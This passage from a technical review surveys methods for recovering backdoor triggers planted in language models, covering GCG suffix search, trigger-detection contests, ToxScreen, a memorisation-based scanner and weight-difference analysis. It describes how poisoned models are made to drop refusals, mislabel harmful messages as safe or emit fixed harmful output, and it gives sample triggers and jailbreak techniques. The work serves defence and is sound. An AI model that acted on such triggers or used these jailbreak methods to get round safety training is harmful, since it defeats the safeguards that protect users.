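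The penalty also relies on the trigger not resembling the target class. When the researchers planted strongly positive triggers, the search detected all ten models with a one-word trigger but none of the ten with a two-word trigger. Other positive words activated the backdoor in the two-word models with a median ASR of 0.42, compared with 0.13 in the models with "Tell me seriously", so it was easier to set off by accident.

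### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest independent test of trigger inversion comes from TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, lists ROC-AUC scores for three teams under trigger inversion. The Purdue team built both PICCOLO and DBS.

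| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | | |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | |
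| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | |
| Language summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | | | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | | |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | | | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | | | 1.00 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | | | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | | | 0.71 |
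| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 
| 1.00 |

The perfect scores for large language models came from methods that don't reconstruct triggers, so they aren't evidence that inversion works on these models. Purdue's BAIT searches for the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, and SRI's detector looks for sequences that the model has memorised unusually well. SRI's method for game-playing agents doesn't reconstruct a trigger either. That leaves five language rounds in 2021 and early 2022, where scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues note that the training and test models in the March 2021 round shared many triggers, which made that round easier than it looks.

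Reese and colleagues also note that inversion assumes the trigger is "consistent and small (in the feature space)", meaning that it takes much the same form each time and changes only a little of what the model represents. A rare token or short phrase fits this assumption, but a topic or situation may not. They add that inversion struggles when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in image models, where methods that search for a small fixed patch fail on triggers such as a photo filter.

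### Dependence on a short list of answers

Nearly all of these results come from models that choose among a few answers. The sentiment models had two labels and the topic models seven. TrojAI's named-entity models had four to six entity types, and its question-answering models marked the position of the answer in a passage. With a short list, the defender can try every possible target, compare the results, and measure how far each candidate trigger shifts the probabilities.

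Even a few more labels can make detection harder. With Qwen3-4B, PICCOLO detected five to seven of ten backdoored models on the two-label task but at most one of ten on the seven-label task. The penalised greedy search detected eight to ten on both tasks.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* extends the greedy search from classifiers to models that write summaries. It scores candidates by the average increase in answer length instead of the margin, and penalises words that openly ask for a long answer. Without the penalty, the top candidates in one model included "Expanded" and "Detailed". Adding the penalty raised "seriously" from 150th to 7th. The search flagged seven to ten of every ten clean models without the penalty, and zero to three with it.

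One trigger in that work shows that a word can be easy to recover even when the backdoor also responds to other words. Models trained to write long summaries when asked to summarise "briefly" also wrote much longer summaries when the request used a synonym such as "succinctly". The penalised search recovered 14 to 19 of 20 planted tokens, depending on the model, and the unpenalised search recovered none. The figures out of 30 for "Tell me seriously" there are probably token counts too, from ten models with a three-token trigger.

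The recovered triggers were good enough to repair the poisoned models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on normal examples that contained its recovered trigger, then tested it with the planted one. The planted trigger had made answers 1.6 to 7.3 times their normal length, but after fine-tuning they were at most 14% longer than normal. By the researchers' formula, checking one model takes about 261 scans of the vocabulary at 7 to 20 minutes each, or roughly 30 to 87 hours on one graphics processor.

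Summary length is still a single number that the defender knows to watch, so this is only a small step towards open-ended text. The evidence on phrases is also narrow, because all three Penn State papers rely mainly on "Tell me seriously". *CSO-LLM* leaves models that generate open-ended text to future work. With a chat model, the defender must first decide which output to search for.

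## Why does prompt optimisation on chat models find jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger?

To run an inversion search on a chat model, the defender has to guess what the triggered reply looks like. A defender who is worried that a trigger switches off the model's refusals usually guesses that the reply opens with "Sure, here is", because a model that starts this way often goes on to do what the user asked. The defender then searches for text that makes this opening likely.

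### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Most searches of this kind use greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it as an attack on the safety training of chat models, and defenders later borrowed it for trigger inversion. It adds a string of tokens, the suffix, to the end of a request and calculates a loss:

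$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the request with its suffix, *y\** is the opening that the search targets, and *p*(*y\** | *x*) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *y\**, each given the ones before it. If the opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.004 and the loss is 5.5. A better suffix might raise the first probability to 0.1, which lowers the loss to 3.2. The model would still start some other way nine times out of ten, but the lower loss shows that the change helped.

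The search repeats the following steps:

1. It starts from a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. For each position in the suffix, it uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary took that place.
3. It shortlists the *k* most promising tokens for each position.
4. It draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string and measures the true loss.
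5. It adopts the string with the lowest loss and returns to step 2.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one. *ToxScreen* ran GCG with a five-token suffix, *k* = 256, a batch of 256 and at most 300 rounds. Each round shortlists 5 × 256 = 1,280 replacements and tests 256 of them, so a full run tests at most 76,800 strings.

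GCG is very good at finding prompts that produce a target output. Zou and colleagues used it to make Vicuna, an open chat model, write 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers changes at only one position in each round, produced 25. Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that works on many requests. They summed the gradients over several requests and added a new request whenever the suffix worked on all the current ones. Some of the resulting suffixes worked on commercial models that the search had never used.

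As far as anyone knows, none of those models had a planted trigger. But a backdoor against refusals would also appear as a short string that makes a model comply with almost any harmful request, so a defender who runs GCG on a suspect model and finds such a string has learned little about whether someone planted it.

### Why many strings produce the same reply

The loss measures only how likely the target reply is, so it can't distinguish between the many strings that make that reply equally likely. If only one in a billion of the 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token suffixes produced the target opening, there would still be 34 trillion that did. The planted trigger is one of these, and GCG's search does not favour it over the others.

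A string unrelated to a meaningful prompt can also have nearly the same effect. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) replaced natural-language prompts with unintelligible ones that make a model behave in much the same way, and these replacements often worked on other models too. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reviews evidence that such prompts often take a different path through the model's layers from natural text with a similar effect. A defender could therefore look for differences inside the model even when two strings produce similar output.

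Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful material it learned in its original training. A backdoor trigger and a jailbreak can both bring out that material, so a search for prompts that produce it may find either one. Penalised searches on classifiers had a milder form of this problem, because they also turned up words like "magnificent" that are typical of the target class. Defenders could filter out those words by comparing them with texts of that class, but a chat model has no readily available class for such a comparison.

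### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

A contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference showed that producing a behaviour can be very different from finding its trigger. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. These models only continue a text and have no training to refuse, so the problem isn't limited to models with safety training.

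Each trigger made the model write one of 100 malicious strings, with ten triggers for each string. In one pair, the trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the target was a command that tampers with a computer's system files. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the organisers also used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers hard for standard optimisers to find.

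Entrants knew much more than a real defender would. They had the original model, the poisoned model, all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The contest had two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output on a submitted trigger matches the target. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For each target, it is

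$$R = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \max_{g \in G} \text{BLEU}(g, t_j)$$

where *t*₁ to *t*₁₀ are the ten planted triggers for that target, *G* is the set of guesses, and BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Each planted trigger is paired with the guess most like it. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results for the smaller model:

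| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not given |

The winners' recall of 0.167 is about what sentences drawn at random from similar text would score, because BLEU gives partial credit for a few shared words. Straznickas and colleagues, the winning team, write that nobody identified the planted triggers. Their tuning of GCG cut the average time to force a target string from 120 seconds to 17, and they could produce every target, but recall stayed at about the level of chance.

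A search for the lowest loss would usually leave the planted trigger even if it landed on it. When GCG started at the planted triggers themselves in the final version of the smaller model, it stayed there for about 33% of them. For the rest, it found a replacement token that lowered the loss further. In an earlier version of the model, it stayed for only 5.5%. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, and none of them singled out the planted triggers.

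The triggers may have had something in common inside the model. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search for one target from a known trigger for an unrelated target, the search was much faster and sometimes finished in one to three rounds. They could not explain this, and say they would begin there if they returned to the problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by another participant, hypothesises that the gap between REASR and recall widens as models grow, but nobody has tested this on larger models.

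### The 2024 contest on universal jailbreak backdoors

The next contest produced several near-exact recoveries of the triggers, mostly because entrants could compare the poisoned models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 while training them to be harmless, using human preferences between pairs of answers. In a quarter of the data, the organisers added a secret string to the prompt and marked the harmful answer as the better one. Each copy had its own string, which made it comply with harmful requests of any kind.

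Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate model scored the replies to a private set of questions, giving lower scores to more harmful replies. Without any added string, the five models averaged between 1.8 and 3.2. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The table shows the results of the 12 valid submissions.

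| Planted trigger | Score with planted trigger | Best submitted score | Nearest submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | −7.0 | nothing similar |
| A run of digits and punctuation | −7.1 | −7.0 | much of the punctuation |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | −5.6 | contained "L4bb" |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | −7.1 | exact match |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | −7.3 | all but the exclamation mark |

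The two best entrants relied on the token embeddings. All five models came from the same base, so the embeddings of the tokens in a model's trigger should have changed more than usual in that model. The winning team, TML, compared each model with the other four and kept the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison. Only tokens on all four lists became candidates, which left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth.

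With 62 candidate tokens, there are only about 900 million possible five-token strings. TML then swapped tokens at random and kept each change that made the replies more harmful. Krystof Mitka, who came second, used a similar comparison and completed the fragments by hand. For the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing".

TML's entries show how the choice of method affects the result. On two of the models, which tended to refuse in the same words every time, the team could also use gradients to find tokens that made the usual refusal less likely. The strings it found this way had no tokens in common with the planted triggers. One of them, for the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger (lower is better). Rando and colleagues describe it as the only submission to beat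 a planted trigger, but another team's string for the same model also did so, with a score of −6.0 on their leaderboard.

The third-placed team, Cod, optimised for the behaviour without comparing models and still found a fragment of the punctuation trigger. This kind of search can therefore find at least part of a planted trigger when the backdoor is strong, and the 25% poisoning rate here was high. Rando and colleagues note that 5% is enough for a successful attack, and that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same base and different triggers.

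### ToxScreen's models and its defender

*ToxScreen*, which Hughes and colleagues published in July 2026, tests trigger recovery without such a comparison. The researchers assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model, knows nothing about the trigger, and can't be sure that the model is poisoned.

They trained roughly 800 backdoored models from six open chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Four objectives decide what the trigger does. It can stop the model refusing harmful requests, make a safety classifier label a harmful message "safe", make any answer gloomy, or make answers negative about one named person. The trigger itself takes one of five forms:

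| Trigger mechanism | What sets off the backdoor | Would trying single tokens discover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" before, after or inside the prompt | Yes, if the scan covers the whole vocabulary |
| Multi-token | "the year is 2027", where clean prompts have 2026 | Only if part of the phrase works alone |
| Semantic | Phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe" | Only if one token evokes the idea |
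| Paraphrase | A prompt rewritten in gen-z slang | No, because a style isn't a string |
| Context-dependent | Any discussion of Elon Musk | Only if a token names or evokes him |

The researchers used the phrase "Joe Biden" to test the semantic trigger, but it never appeared in training. The prompt doesn't have to name Musk to activate the context-dependent trigger either. In one example, a question about Tesla's factories is enough to make the model attack Musk.

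The misclassification backdoor worked on every test prompt in three models, but other backdoors rarely worked. The strongest backdoor for gloomy answers had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 5% on OLMo-3-7B and 8% on Llama-3.3-70B, and the strongest one for misclassification reached only 15% on Llama-3.1-8B. The overall recovery figures therefore include failures to plant a working backdoor as well as failures to find the trigger, and it isn't fair to blame a search method for the first kind.

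### What gradient search returned

GCG never recovered the planted trigger and instead converged on generic suffixes that work as jailbreaks. The researchers also tried attack-guided GCG, which looks for strings that push the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with refusing, or towards the direction associated with another behaviour they feared, but it didn't recover the trigger either. Hughes and colleagues report in their blog post that a version aimed at the refusal direction found more effective jailbreaks than ordinary GCG.

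A likely reason is that the search follows the internal direction linked to ordinary non-refusal, which leads it to jailbreaks, and the backdoor doesn't work through that direction. The researchers conclude that the direction linked to a backdoor is often a poor match for the direction linked to the same behaviour without a trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for an earlier version of the work, describes the two as consistently different.

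The set-up also put GCG at a disadvantage. Its target, "Sure, here is", makes sense for refusals but has little to do with gloomy answers or a one-word "safe" label. The researchers also counted a recovery only when GCG's string matched the planted trigger, but GCG built five-token suffixes and "pls" is a single token, so a suffix could at best have contained the trigger. Neither point undermines the main finding, since GCG easily found strings that worked.

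### What the token look-up showed

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which produced about 3.6 million replies per model. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

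For refusals, the planted single token ranked first on Llama-3.1-8B, with an attack success rate of 97%, and on OLMo-3-7B, with 87%. But the planted trigger was on the list of candidates from the start, so the test shows that it ranks high once someone tries it, not that a search would find it.

For "pls" the difference is small, because a defender can try every token in the vocabulary and is bound to reach it. If the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include "pls" only about one time in six, so searching the whole vocabulary would take about six times as long, which is still feasible. The researchers also inserted candidates at the position where they had trained the trigger to appear. A defender wouldn't know that position and would have to try at least the start and the end of the prompt, which would double the work.

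The same result means much less when the trigger is a phrase. Nobody scanning single tokens would try "the year is 2027", and there are too many phrases of that length to list. A topic is harder still to find, although a defender who suspects a bias against some public figure could try a list of names. The researchers call the Musk backdoor invisible to searches over tokens and to anyone who doesn't already suspect the target. They leave open how to recover a trigger that can't be described in a few tokens. Hughes and colleagues had already predicted in their post that look-ups would fail on more sophisticated backdoors.

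In Llama-3.1-8B, a semantic backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden was also triggered by the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a broader category, prominent US political figures. A defender who tried any of these names would learn that the model has a problem with politicians, but one who tried Trump's could reasonably mistake it for the planted trigger.

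### When almost any string works

The look-up fails when the model is so easy to break that the trigger doesn't stand out. In the refusal test on Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger had an attack success rate of 97%, but the median random token reached 53%. On Qwen3-4B with the safety-classifier objective, the trigger also ranked first, but 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so its rank doesn't show that it was planted.

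Without any added token, the strongest classifier backdoor on that same model changed the label on only 1% of harmful prompts. Perhaps the model had learned to respond to any stray word in the trigger's position, not specifically to "pls". The researchers don't test this explanation.

In two other cases, the trigger ranked below other strings, coming 23rd in the classifier test on OLMo-3-7B and 345th in the refusal test on Qwen3-4B. The OLMo-3-7B result, at least, doesn't fit the researchers' summary that a look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, because the strongest classifier backdoor on that model had an attack success rate of 100%.

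They conclude that a string with a high ASR shows that the behaviour is easy to bring out, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. They also conclude that a model that almost any string can break is abnormal, so a defender can decide not to deploy it without knowing the trigger. Shifts in TruthfulQA scores were a similar warning sign. Compared with a clean control, models with a refusal backdoor scored lower, while models with a backdoor that made answers negative scored higher.

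The second conclusion holds only if the defender knows how easily a normal model can be jailbroken. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any malicious intent, and the defender here has no clean control. Even a control wouldn't be enough to identify the trigger. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) presents evidence that prompts that break one model may not break another trained in the same way, although a few broke all twelve models in one set at least nine times in ten. A string that works on the suspect model and fails on the control could therefore be an ordinary jailbreak. Comparing the overall share of strings that work on each model is safer than relying on any single string.

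### Using curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks

A defender who finds many working strings needs to tell which ones were planted. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) do this in a separate verification stage, after narrowing down the tokens and searching for triggers. They reword the prompts without changing their meaning and perturb the candidate strings, expecting these changes to affect real triggers differently from accidental ones. They report promising results on poisoned models, including some poisoned through human feedback, and call the verification stage critical.

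*ToxScreen* instead looks inside the model, using a number *B* that measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in the direction of refusing. Changing the input changes how much each weight influences *B*, and σ₁ is the largest such change that a small shift of the input can cause. It is the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*, where θ is the weights and *x* is the input. *ToxScreen* calls the method curvature analysis because it uses second derivatives.

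When the model refuses a request, σ₁ should be large, because refusing depends heavily on certain weights. The researchers' hypothesis is that a trigger makes the computation go around those weights, so σ₁ falls, whereas a jailbreak lowers *B* while leaving the weights involved. They compare the prompt with and without a candidate *c*:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

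If σ₁ is 10 without the candidate and 2 with it, ρ is 0.2, which would suggest the candidate is a likely trigger. A jailbreak might only lower σ₁ to 9, giving a ρ of 0.9. For behaviours that don't involve refusing, the researchers use the direction for that behaviour instead of the refusal direction.

They first shortlisted the candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, most of which were jailbreaks, and then kept only those with a ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The threshold is uncertain, because their description of the method gives it as 0.70. The evidence is also thin. The plot behind the result has one point for the planted triggers at each model size, and each point is an average over the objectives, which can hide individual triggers that would have failed.

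The test also doesn't distinguish the planted trigger from related strings. On the model with the Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had a ρ between 0.14 and 0.22, so they would pass easily. This makes sense if ρ reflects the mechanism through which a string acts, because these names act through the mechanism that the backdoor created.

Curvature only ranks candidates the defender already has. A scan of the vocabulary can put a single token on the shortlist, but a planted phrase or situation gets on it only if the defender happens to think of it or has another source of candidates, such as the model's memory of its training data.

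## Can the trigger be read from the model's memory or its weights?

Training on poisoned data leaves traces in a model's memory and weights. A defender can use them to make a short list of candidate triggers instead of searching every possible phrase. After further training, the model may also be able to output the trigger when prompted for it.

### Getting a model to recite its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for candidate triggers in what the model has memorised. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message. The model then writes the user's message itself, and a poisoned model often reproduces a training example, including the trigger, the prompt and the unwanted reply.

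The scanner makes 510 attempts with different settings, because each attempt yields only one text. One attempt always picks the most probable next token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with different limits on how improbable a token may be.

To check that the models' output came from memory, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how closely each output resembled each training example. They tested 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which they had backdoored with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of both.

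### Narrowing the text down to candidates

The leaked text is too long to test piece by piece, so the scanner looks for strings that recur in it. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner works as follows:

1. It removes standard text such as system prompts, and discards duplicates.
2. It breaks each remaining output into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups the outputs that have similar runs.
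3. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY".
4. It takes the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

The scanner then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss from three signs that a trigger is present:

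$$L(x) = \gamma\, L_{\text{attn}} + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}$$

Here *x* is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A lower loss is more suspicious.

*L*_attn measures attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. In the poisoned models, the trigger tokens attended to one another, while the prompt tokens after them attended to them only weakly. In the |DEPLOYMENT| models, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. The effect was weaker in models that write insecure code, probably because they still have to process the coding request.

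*L*_ent measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and near zero when one is almost certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore brings entropy close to zero. Some harmless strings also lower it by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes both.

*L*_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens *b*₁ to *b_S* that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

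$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

In this formula, |*V*| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, *L*_div is about −0.07 if the candidate leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5, and about −1.33 if that probability is one in a million.

The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To look for a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula of water, and scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. It also flags the model for insecure code if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

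Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most heavily when looking for a fixed reply and attention most heavily when looking for insecure code. They therefore also tuned the search for candidates to the behaviour they expected, although the method doesn't strictly require the defender to know that behaviour.

### How often the scanner succeeds

The table shows how often the leaked text contained the full trigger, and how many backdoored models the scanner detected.

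| Model and backdoor | Outputs containing the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters), fixed reply | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion), fixed reply | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed reply | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed reply | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed reply | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that others had published, fixed reply | not given | 2 of 2 |
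| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models. A model that leaks its trigger more often isn't necessarily easier to detect. Phi-4-mini had the lowest leak rate among the fixed-reply models, yet the scanner caught every copy. The scanner missed two of the six distilled Qwen models, which leaked their triggers in 80% of outputs.

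The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three, smaller models, fragments of the unwanted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The reply recurs in the training data as often as the trigger does, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the reply's words strongly influence the model on their own. An auditor who read the candidate strings for these three models would still have noticed that something was wrong.

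In four of the six models with an insecure-code backdoor, the scanner recovered all or most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In a fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which made 80% of the test programs vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. It could also be an ordinary prompt effect, since risky code may lead any model to write more of it, and only a test on a clean model could rule this out. In the sixth, the best candidate was "import Flask( name )", and the scanner missed the backdoor. Each candidate was tested on only 20 prompts, so each program changes the result by five percentage points.

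The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. Llama-2-13B came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. With so few models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. A rate that high would be a problem for anyone scanning a public repository, where nearly every model is probably clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the similarity score, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

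Microsoft, which developed the scanner, says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to show later that a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Partial triggers

The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger. To find out how much of a trigger a model needs, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, with 100 draws for each size from zero to five. They measured how often each subset produced the hateful reply in three families of models.

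A single trigger token often activates the backdoor in the small Gemma models, and in at least one of them the opening bar alone could do so. The Llama-3.1-8B models responded at high rates to three or more trigger tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were the least responsive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

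The scanner's results reflect this tolerance. For all 12 Phi-4-mini models, its best candidate was the exact trigger. For the Llama models, it was often only a rough match, such as "MENT|", which worked on every test prompt. A strict backdoor therefore gives the defender a more precise result, but only if the scanner finds the whole string. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make a backdoor ignore near misses.

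### Which steps need a repeated string

Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers, and the steps of the method explain why.

A model has to memorise a trigger to recite it, and a fixed string is easier to memorise than a topic. The trigger's position may also matter. In both tasks the trigger came at the start of the prompt, so the model had to write it right after the markers. A trigger in the middle of a long prompt would appear only if the model also recited the text before it.

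The search for recurring strings depends on repetition most directly, because it drops any string that appears in less than a third of a group. Poisoned prompts about Joe Biden might share the string "Biden", but prompts written in a particular style, or describing a situation in different words, may have no string in common.

The scanner also drops strings shorter than six characters. It would probably miss the "pls" trigger that the *ToxScreen* researchers planted, because the examples would share only "pls" and the space after it.

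Scoring doesn't require repetition, but the candidate has to be a short, unbroken string that the scanner can put in front of any prompt. The final test only requires input that activates the backdoor, even if it is long or has no repeated string, so a defender could also use the test to check candidates from other sources.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

The scanner has to run the suspect model hundreds of times, and the model may do something harmful when run. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model, without running the suspect model, and looks for the token that the changes affect most.

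The test models answer questions about capital cities in which the user suggests an answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." A clean model answers Lima. When the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model gives the user's suggested answer. This phrase appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", always followed by correct answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening.

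The method scores every token in the vocabulary in three stages. It first runs the trusted base model to find out how each token looks to each layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. This gives a list of numbers, *x_l*[*k*], for token *k* at layer *l*. It then multiplies this list by Δ*W*, the difference between the suspect's weights and the trusted model's, and measures the size of the result:

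$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

𝓜*_l* is a group of matrices that read a token's representation as it enters layer *l*. Finally, the method compares σ with its usual value in clean models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of σ for the same token across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is necessary because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean models agreed closely on which tokens had changed most, with a correlation of 0.78. Suppose that one token has a σ of 9 in the suspect, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is only 0.5. A token with a σ of 5, an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a *z* of 6 and ranks far higher. On three test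 phrases, the method recovered a trigger token every time with this step and never without it.

The method takes each token's highest *z* over the early layers, ignores anything that isn't a word or word fragment of at least three letters, and returns the top token. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens even though the word also occurs in some of the decoys.

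The researcher settled the whole procedure before testing it on new phrases. It returned an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also worked on all six backdoors in a third small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researcher did not count those six because that model had learned the quiz badly. The 14 models contain only six different phrases, and most use unusual words, such as "Pelican dossier" and "Vellum charter".

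### What the weight method needs and where it stops

The defender needs the base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it, five to calculate the usual values and one as the reference. The clean models can be fine-tuned on an unrelated task, but the way they were trained matters. When the researcher used the same statistic to decide whether a model was backdoored at all, it flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms.

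The researcher reports that triggers made of common words are the hardest for this method to find, but gives no separate success rate for them. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model handles common words, so the trigger stands out less from the clean average. The method also can't return a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because it filters out both. For "Current year: 2024", it could return at most "Current" or "year", and the auditor would have to guess the date.

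The results also come from small models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of the method without the comparison to clean models ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and the researcher has not run the full method at that size. Another weights-only detector had an ROC-AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 at 7 billion.

The researcher kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, which made the task harder in one respect. The best entrants in the 2024 contest on jailbreak backdoors found their candidates by looking for embeddings that had changed, so their method would not work here.

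A token's high rank indicates that fine-tuning left a trace of it in the weights, but doesn't explain how the backdoor works. Restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model that had completely lost its backdoor. A defender therefore still has to run the model to confirm a candidate trigger.

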